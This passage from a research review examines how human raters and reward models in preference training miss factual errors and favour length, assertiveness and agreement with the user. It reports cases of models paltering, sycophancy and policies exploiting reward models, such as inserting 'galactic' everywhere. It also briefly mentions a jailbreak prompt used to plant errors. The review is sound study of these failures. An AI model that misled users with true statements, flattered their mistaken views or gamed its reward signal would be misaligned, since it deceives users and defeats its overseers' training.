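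Some of the misleading replies contained no false statement, so checking each sentence for truth would miss them. Liang and colleagues counted paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an assistant praises a fund's past returns and omits its high risk. Paltering became 57.8% more common in the shop. In a statistical model of how well customers' purchases turned out, the loss associated with each instance of paltering also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unsupported claims stayed at a little over 0.5.

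The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false claims, because a language model counted the cases and human judges agreed poorly with one another about which replies were misleading. The effect was also much smaller across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant than in the shopping scenarios. Paltering rose by 7.9% and unsupported claims by 9.4%. The trained models came from the same earlier project as the shopping scenarios, so those scenarios are close to a worst case, in which users can't check what they are told and the model is rewarded for pleasing them immediately.

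### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT does better than GPT-3 but worse than the supervised model. The comparison with GPT-3 helps a developer decide whether to fine-tune a pretrained model at all, but only the comparison with the supervised model shows the effect of preference training. Comparing only the pretrained and final models would lead us to credit preference training for InstructGPT's improvement and, in Li's results, to blame it for harm that came mostly from imitation.

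Raters' chance to check claims also matters. Stiennon's raters had short posts to check against and judged that accuracy improved. Wen's had three minutes with a long passage and accepted more errors. Liang's customers could see only prices, and false claims became more common. These studies differ in too many other ways for a controlled comparison, but their results follow the order we would expect from the Sydney Harbour Bridge calculations. InstructGPT's closed-domain result doesn't fit this order neatly, perhaps because raters were told to put helpfulness first. Raters have to be able to see an error and be willing to reject a response because of it. Experiments suggest that an assertive tone makes errors harder to see.

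The tests also measure different things. A multiple-choice question tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a list. In free text, the model has to choose what to assert, and it can hedge or decline. InstructGPT could avoid falsehoods on TruthfulQA by saying it had no comment, while Li's models had to pick one of the options. A multiple-choice test of Liang's shopping assistant would have shown much less change than its replies to customers did.

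Apart from Liang's, these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and the open models in them had at most about 7 billion parameters. Their error rates are no guide to those of current assistants, which developers train with a wider mix of rewards. Liang's experiment used a newer but still small model and found the same divergence between satisfaction and truth that Wen had found with Llama 2. The result of the control run is the most likely to apply to current assistants, because the run changed only the reward and the outcome changed with it.

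## Experiments on what raters notice and reward

Studies that compare raters' choices with a separate record of the errors in each text help show whether raters miss factual errors or notice them and prefer the text anyway.

### Which errors lower a rating

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave the same 900 texts to two groups of online workers. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group marked whether each text had any of ten kinds of error, including bad grammar, repetition and factual mistakes. The other group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score.

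Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misreporting information from the prompt) lowered them much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest.

The scorers had no instruction to check facts and may not have noticed the factual errors, so the small penalty for these errors doesn't prove that they cared little about truth. The regression also relied on the other group's marks. If those workers missed many factual errors, the regression treated faulty texts as sound, which would make the penalty look smaller than it was. Workers agreed with one another least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), which are easy to recognise.

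Workers' general impressions of a response also affected which errors they marked. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers scored it below the response it was paired with more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses, although neither kind of error depends on the prompt.

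Raters who can see the source text penalise invented facts, at least when there are several. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,000 of the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They used GPT-4 to split each summary into single statements and check each one against the post, then used the Bradley-Terry model to rank features of the summaries by how often they appeared in the preferred summary. Having more than two invented facts was the least favoured feature. Having exactly one made little difference, and having none ranked seventh, below clarity, fluency and matching the post's purpose and style.

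The estimated strengths imply that a summary with no invented facts would beat one with more than two about 85% of the time. This probably overstates the effect of invented facts, because the method credits every feature of a winning summary with the win, and summaries without invented facts also tended to be clearer and more fluent.

### Errors in assertive text

Hosking and colleagues then had models write 1,500 more texts, most of them under instructions that the workers could not see. These instructions were to write authoritatively and persuasively, to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

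| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: workers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Workers marked the most factual errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest, and marked the fewest in the assertive texts, about a quarter of which contained errors according to the researchers. Even if every mark was correct, the workers caught at most 9% of the faulty assertive texts, compared with 21% of the faulty texts written without an instruction and 57% of the faulty cautious texts.

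The researchers checked only about 60 texts per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to about two texts, too few to show whether assertive texts contained more errors. The evidence that workers missed more errors in assertive texts is stronger, because the gap between the two sets of marks is large. However, the researchers knew their own hypothesis, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

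A third group of workers rated how assertive each text was. These ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but this does not show that assertiveness raises scores. Readers may find a text more assertive because it is good, or a more capable model may write text that is both better and more confident. Evasive replies could also contribute to the correlation, since they are likely to seem both timid and unhelpful.

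The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause, since the researchers chose them. Assertive texts scored slightly higher than those with no instruction, and cautious texts scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also made the texts shorter and raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lower scores more than any other error. A cleaner test would give raters the same claims in an assertive and a cautious tone.

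If assertiveness raises scores, preference training should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this result preliminary because the two models differ in many ways besides their preference training.

### Planted errors

Researchers can test how raters respond to a known error by planting it in an answer. Wu and Aji (2023, *Style Over Substance*) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions, and corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some versions had minor factual errors, mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Others had major ones, including bad advice such as relieving stress with ten cups of coffee a day or with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Others had spelling or grammar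 mistakes but no factual errors. Each type of answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

The raters were 377 crowd workers and 20 people whom the study calls experts. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the questions' subjects. Wu and Aji converted the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with a reward gap of 1 equal to about 174 points. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, counting ties as half a win.

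| Version of the answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

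Length affected the crowd's ratings more than factual accuracy did. Their ratings imply that they would prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time. They rated long answers with major factual errors and long answers with bad grammar almost equally. The ratings also imply that, given two long answers, they would choose the correct one over the one with major errors only 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the Sydney Harbour Bridge calculation, where one rater in five knew the date and the rest guessed.

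The questions needed no special knowledge, and anyone who read the advice about coffee could have rejected it. The crowd workers had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering, but many may not have read closely. Wu and Aji also found that crowd workers tended to favour whichever answer came first.

### Agreement with the user

Some errors please raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Its raters judged responses as if they had written the requests themselves, so agreeing with the user was close to agreeing with the rater. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used a regression to predict the rater's choice from these features.

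Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Users are often right, so this does not show that raters rewarded false agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual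 claim, but only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter.

Most of the reward for agreement in that dataset may therefore have been deserved. Other datasets gave different results on the same kind of invalid claim. Votes from a public comparison site favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study diverse values, slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved rewards for agreement could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

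Sharma and colleagues also tested false agreement. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Crowd workers then chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. The persuasive response was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, which made the test hard. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception sounded more plausible. As far as the researchers knew, the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't easily explain their mistakes. More likely, they failed to recognise a well-argued falsehood.

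### Lawyers and longer answers

The case for comparing answers rather than scoring them has rested largely on researchers' experience of collecting data. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this case more directly, with 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis.

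Each lawyer compared answers in pairs on some tasks and scored individual answers against a rubric on others. The rubric was a list of criteria, each worth points, that legal experts had written for the task. The median time was 1.92 minutes to compare a pair and 4.73 minutes to score an answer with the rubric. Lawyers preferred the answer from the higher quality level in 66.9% of comparisons. When they used the rubric, they gave that answer the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

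Pooling made the difference larger. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. When these were combined, the two levels came out in the intended order in 83 to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair, compared with 53 to 60% for average rubric scores. This supports collecting many quick comparisons, since individual raters' mistakes partly cancel out. However, the rubrics may have been a weak baseline, because the two answers received the same number of points in about three quarters of the comparisons of individual criteria.

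Pooling judgements does not cancel a preference that the raters share. The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have outscored every lawyer who read carefully. To separate quality from length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons they had already made. Each excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter before. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

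A simple model divides the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that does not. It assumes that the rewriting reversed the first and left the second alone:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437.$$

Subtracting the equations gives $L = 0.133$, and adding them gives $Q = 0.070$. Length therefore accounts for 0.133 of the 0.203 advantage over chance, or about two thirds. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one 57% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for length's share is wide, at about 44 to 94%.

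This casts doubt on the claim that comparisons measured quality better than rubrics, since much of what they measured may have been length. Length may also explain why comparisons were quick, because it takes little time to see which answer is longer. But the two-thirds figure can't be treated as a measure of bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the instruction to write at greater length may have improved the weaker answers. Yang and colleagues also did not plant any false statements, so their results don't show whether lawyers would choose a long answer with a wrong citation over a short correct one.

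### Expert raters

The largest measured improvement comes from Wu and Aji. Their experts' ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one of the same length with several major errors 83% of the time, compared with 59% for the crowd. A short correct answer would beat a long one with major errors 69% of the time for experts and 42% for the crowd. In the bridge calculation, the same-length result corresponds to an increase in the share of raters who notice the error from about one in five to about two in three.

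The experts were not much better than the crowd with small errors. They preferred a correct answer to one with a single minor error about 54% of the time, compared with 52% for the crowd. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, so small differences between their ratings are uncertain. They also spent about two minutes on each, and some of their advantage may have come from care rather than education.

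Specialists in a subject can catch errors that educated readers would miss. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) hired specialists in seven fields to mark errors in answers to 698 questions and choose between an answer from Reddit and one from GPT-4. One specialist rejected a claim that uranium is rare, citing the World Nuclear Association. The specialists preferred GPT-4's answer 80.7% of the time. Their agreement averaged 0.36, where 0 is the level expected by chance, and ranged from 0.59 in law to 0.01 in physics. The study had no non-specialists for comparison, so it does not measure how much expertise helped, but it does show that specialists can disagree about which answer is better.

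Unexpectedly, lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the intended better answer less often than those with four to seven years (55.7% versus 74.3%). The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or their idea of good work may have differed from the one in the model's instructions.

### Checking tools, specific questions and more time

None of these experiments compared raters who had checking tools with similar raters who did not. Sharma and colleagues withheld internet access to imitate raters judging something beyond their knowledge. Hosking and colleagues told the workers who marked errors to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but those workers still missed most of the errors the researchers found. One reason may have been lack of time. Workers received £0.60 for checking two texts, and their median rate of more than £13 an hour implies that they typically spent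 less than three minutes on both. How much a search engine helps probably depends on whether raters have the time, and are paid, to use it.

Asking about specific errors had mixed results. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the workers who marked errors from a list also gave overall scores. Almost every kind of error correlated more strongly with these scores than with the scores of workers who had not seen the list. The researchers take this as evidence that the questions changed what people valued. But the same people gave both the marks and the scores, which could strengthen the correlation even if the questions had no effect.

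Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This did not make the crowd workers check accuracy, and it did not significantly improve their judgements. On accuracy alone, they rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955, which implies that the correct answer would win 51% of the time, compared with 55% when raters answered a single overall question.

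The evidence on extra time is only observational. The lawyers chose the intended better answer 64.9% of the time in the faster half of their evaluations and 70.8% of the time in the slower half. Yang and colleagues did not assign anyone more time, so the slower evaluations may have come from more careful lawyers or from different tasks. The intended better answer was also nearly always longer, so the difference may not reflect better judgement. In Wen's reading experiment, raters' errors still rose when judgements were untimed.

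## Tests of what reward models have learned

A reward model learns from raters who often miss errors and tend to like long, confident answers, so it could learn to do the same. It could also judge more accurately than its raters, because it starts out as a language model that has already learned many facts. To find out which, researchers change one property of a text, keep the rest the same, and check whether the score changes as it should. For example, adding a false statement should lower the score, while turning a paragraph into a bulleted list should barely change it.

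### Edited summaries

Stiennon and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on the reward models behind their Reddit summarisers. They had raters make minimal edits to improve some summaries, then compared the scores before and after. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

Another test reversed the roles of the people in a summary, much like changing "my boyfriend lied to me" to "I lied to my boyfriend". The larger model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model did so in 92.9%. The two versions contain nearly the same words, so the models had learned something about who did what. However, a reversed summary is sometimes odd enough to reject without reading the post, so summaries that misread the post in a plausible way would be a harder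 test.

The larger model did much worse when an improving edit also shortened the summary. It chose the better version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. This put it 13.8 points behind people on shortening edits, compared with 1.3 points on edits in general. People also chose shortening edits less often than other improvements, but the reward model favoured longer summaries more strongly than they did.

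In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) describe the same amplification in data for chat assistants. In open preference datasets, the longer response is preferred 56 to 63% of the time. Length is a weak clue, but it is present in every pair and easy to compute, and a network can lower its loss by relying on it.

### Factual errors in RewardBench 2

Testing whether a reward model catches errors that raters miss requires texts whose errors have been established separately, because agreement with raters can't show this. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test, built from 475 questions people had asked chat assistants. Language models wrote some answers normally and others after being told to make subtle factual errors. Two other language models then judged whether each answer was accurate, and the researchers kept only the answers on which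 both agreed. Each test item has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and a reward model passes if it ranks the accurate one first. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Model | Factuality | Average over six areas |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 79.5% |
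| Skywork-Reward, the earlier version (8 billion) | 69.9% | 73.1% |

The best factuality score among the leading models in 2025 was 87.2%, and *VERA* (October 2026), a paper on training language models as judges, still cites it for comparison. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are general assistants that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges. Both models date from 2025, so their scores don't show how well current assistants would do.

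Skywork-Reward-V2 failed 15.4% of the items. A model fails an item if any of the three inaccurate answers outranks the accurate one, so its error rate on single pairs must be between 5.1% and 15.4%. The implied error rate for Wu and Aji's crowd workers, on long answers with major errors, was 41%. The texts were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a good reward model can catch factual errors that many raters would miss. Some of that ability comes from the language model it was trained from. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, the choice of starting model affected the scores, overwhelmingly so in mathematics. The choice of preference data also affected the scores, and the best mixture for factuality was different from the best one for safety.

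Errors that a model makes naturally are probably harder to catch than planted ones. To plant an error, a model has to write something to which it would normally assign a lower probability than the truth, and a reward model built from a similar language model can use the same knowledge to give the error a lower score. The model assigned a high probability to a natural error, and the reward model may share the mistake. RewardBench 2 combines both kinds in one score, so it doesn't measure the difference. The researchers' labelling also favours easy cases, because they counted an answer as accurate if both judges missed an error and dropped it if only one caught the error.

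### A wrong word against better formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can detect a factual error when the wrong answer has the more appealing style. One example uses Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that it illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a third version that kept the wrong word and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

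If these are Bradley-Terry rewards, they imply that raters would choose the correct sentence over its incorrect version 50.2% of the time, and the longer incorrect sentence over the correct one 54.5% of the time. The second preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18, but with β at 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer incorrect sentence over the correct one by about six.

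To build the full test, the researchers started with pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. For general questions, they used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o add factual errors to its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and programming, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong solution. A fourth area covers safety. GPT-4o then rewrote every response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

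- **Easy:** the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

A model that ignored style would score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard. In 2024, Skywork-Reward, then one of the best reward models, scored 46.6% on Hard, which is worse than guessing. In 2026, a reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on a popular set of preference pairs still scored only 42.4% on Hard, compared with 70.6% on Normal and 87.6% on Easy. All three levels use the same underlying pairs, so the 45-point difference between Easy and Hard comes from style.

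Newer judges do better by writing out their reasons before choosing. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the differences between two responses, label each as material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria, and then choose. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. A correct choice earned reward only to the extent that the listed differences matched a checked set, so the model could not earn reward by choosing on length and inventing a reason afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench overall and 73.1% on the general questions with planted errors. The comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, so these may not be the highest scores.

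The same model scored lower than an older reward model on the ordinary chat questions of the original RewardBench (89.4% against 99.2%) but higher on the harder chat questions (82.6% against 69.5%). The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One possible explanation is that good style usually accompanies good content in ordinary comparisons, so scoring that ignores style loses useful evidence.

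### Biases in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). The oldest model, based on a small model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

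All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without a hedge.

Reward models' preference for answers that agree with the user was harder to attribute to ignorance. Fein and colleagues used only questions where a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

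The study also measured how strongly rewards correlate with the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, the researchers calculated the probability that each of ten language models assigned to the text, compared with the median of the other nine. A response that is unusually probable under one model is, roughly, written in that model's style. The size of the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in reward rankings associated with a model's style, about 1% on average and 4 to 16% for individual models. Some of the correlation may reflect quality, since a model with a recognisable style may also write better answers.

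Such preferences can be very specific. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) deleted the "rather than" clause from sentences that had one, and all four reward models tested scored the longer originals higher. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began apologising persistently, and the training run collapsed. They give this single illustration without figures, so it shows that the fault can occur but not how often.

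### Corrections and their cost

Collecting better comparisons is expensive. Wang and colleagues instead changed how much each existing comparison counted. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the model's performance on Easy and Hard, then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it worse on Easy and better on Hard. They wanted it to do worse on Easy because some of its original success there came from style. They compare their method with SteerRM, which suppresses internal features associated with style and needs no retraining.

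Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the reward as a sum of non-negative factors. Training pushes these factors towards zero, which is meant to leave only those that matter across many examples.

The table gives the change in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points. The methods started from different reward models, so the table is not a ranking. The Hard figure in the last row follows from the other three.

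| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by difficulty | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Reweighting by difficulty and subject | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| Non-negative factors | +6.5 | +0.4 | about +2.5 | +3.1 |

The Normal column is the most informative about factual errors because style can't help or hurt there, and accuracy in that column hardly changes. The corrections make style less likely to override what the model can detect, but they don't help it detect more. In the last row, reducing the correlation between length and reward on Hard from 0.488 to 0.123 was not enough to raise accuracy, which stayed at about 36%. Most of the overall gain came from safety questions, and the other three areas improved by less than half a point on average.

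Wang and colleagues calculated their weights from RM-Bench comparisons, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent check. Accuracy on that benchmark fell by 1.4 points with the first set of weights and by 4.3 points with the second.

Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models directly. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged this list over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction $p$ that stands for length. They then removed that direction from every response:

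$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This reduced the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing a direction for hedging left average accuracy at 70.1%, and the models scored expressions of doubt more favorably where their own ranking was wrong.

The method failed on agreement with the user, because removing that direction also reduced agreement when the user was right. The model presumably uses the same internal signal in both cases. Training a judge for one purpose can also make it worse at another. In *VERA*, training improved an 8-billion-parameter judge on the five other parts of RewardBench 2, but its safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4%.

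### Good rankings and good training

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. In best-of-16 sampling, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87 across 113 reward models, and factuality was the most predictive of the six areas. The benchmark was less predictive for PPO training, where reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some reward models with higher scores produced worse policies because they came from a different starting model than the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary for RLHF but "not sufficient".

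A reward model can rank most answers correctly and still have a few serious blind spots. Training a policy can expose blind spots that a benchmark misses, because the policy keeps producing new texts and moves towards whatever scores well, while the benchmark contains only texts that its compilers chose. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes a long, wrong solution to a mathematics problem that scored higher than 99.8% of all the responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy trained on a reward model alone came to put the word "galactic" in almost every story it wrote, whatever the prompt. A fixed test would have caught the reward model's preference for that word only if someone had thought to include it.

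## Simulated judges and the measurement of overoptimisation

A policy that puts "galactic" into every story earns more reward without writing better stories. The reward model's score is a proxy reward that stands in for the gold reward, people's judgement of quality. Overoptimisation begins when the gold reward falls as the proxy reward keeps rising. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores can't see this happen.

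### A curve drawn with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against one of their early reward models, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Raters then compared each summariser's output with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, its predictions were anti-correlated with the raters' choices.

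The paper prints eight summaries by a policy from the far end of this curve. All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", and most end with a plea for help in misspelt slang. The researchers say the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, but the damage probably went beyond style. Six of the eight mention an attempted compromise, which appears in none of the posters' own summaries. One poster describes a girlfriend who covers her tracks on social networks, while the policy's summary describes her as "obsessively snooping through personal stuff".

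A fixed formula can be a worse target than a learned reward. ROUGE, for example, scores a summary by how much wording it shares with a reference. When the team used ROUGE to select the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Curves like this are expensive to measure with human raters. Each one needs many win-rate measurements, and measuring a win rate near 60% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,400 comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a program in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

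1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the gold reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
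4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold model can score any number of responses with little effort, so the researchers could follow the gold reward closely throughout optimisation. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

### Two laws and where they peak

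Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to each curve, so this $\beta$ is not the weight on the KL penalty. In the best-of-$n$ formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate at which gold reward rises, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

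The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

By these formulas, best-of-$n$ sampling loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at $e$ (about 2.7) times its peak distance.

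Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for a best-of-$n$ experiment. These values are invented, but the KL divergence for each $n$ follows from the standard formula $\text{KL} = \ln n - (n-1)/n$.

| Samples per prompt, $n$ | KL | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
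| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first 16 samples provide 90% of the possible gain, which peaks at 148 samples. Going from 148 to 1,000 reduces the gain only slightly, but at 60,000 the developer has done 400 times as much work as at the peak and lost a third of the gain. The gain would disappear at about 24 million samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose only roughly in line with $d$.

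Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same change in gold reward, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both. The methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human raters. At the same average reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, but PPO had moved further from the supervised model.

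### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. A smaller $\beta$ makes the peak higher and later.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss from 0.693, the level of pure guessing, to 0.686. Going over the same comparisons four times reduced it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The threshold did not depend on model size, which the researchers warn contradicts some of their other internal findings.

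Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both exploited the reward model at about the same rate. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far weaker than current models. The researchers also expected that their laws might break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the reward.

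Gao and colleagues found that the weight on the KL penalty, the usual protection against a faulty reward, did not affect the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy. A heavier penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so the developer could have got the same gold reward by ending training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers had some evidence that this result was sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used default ones.

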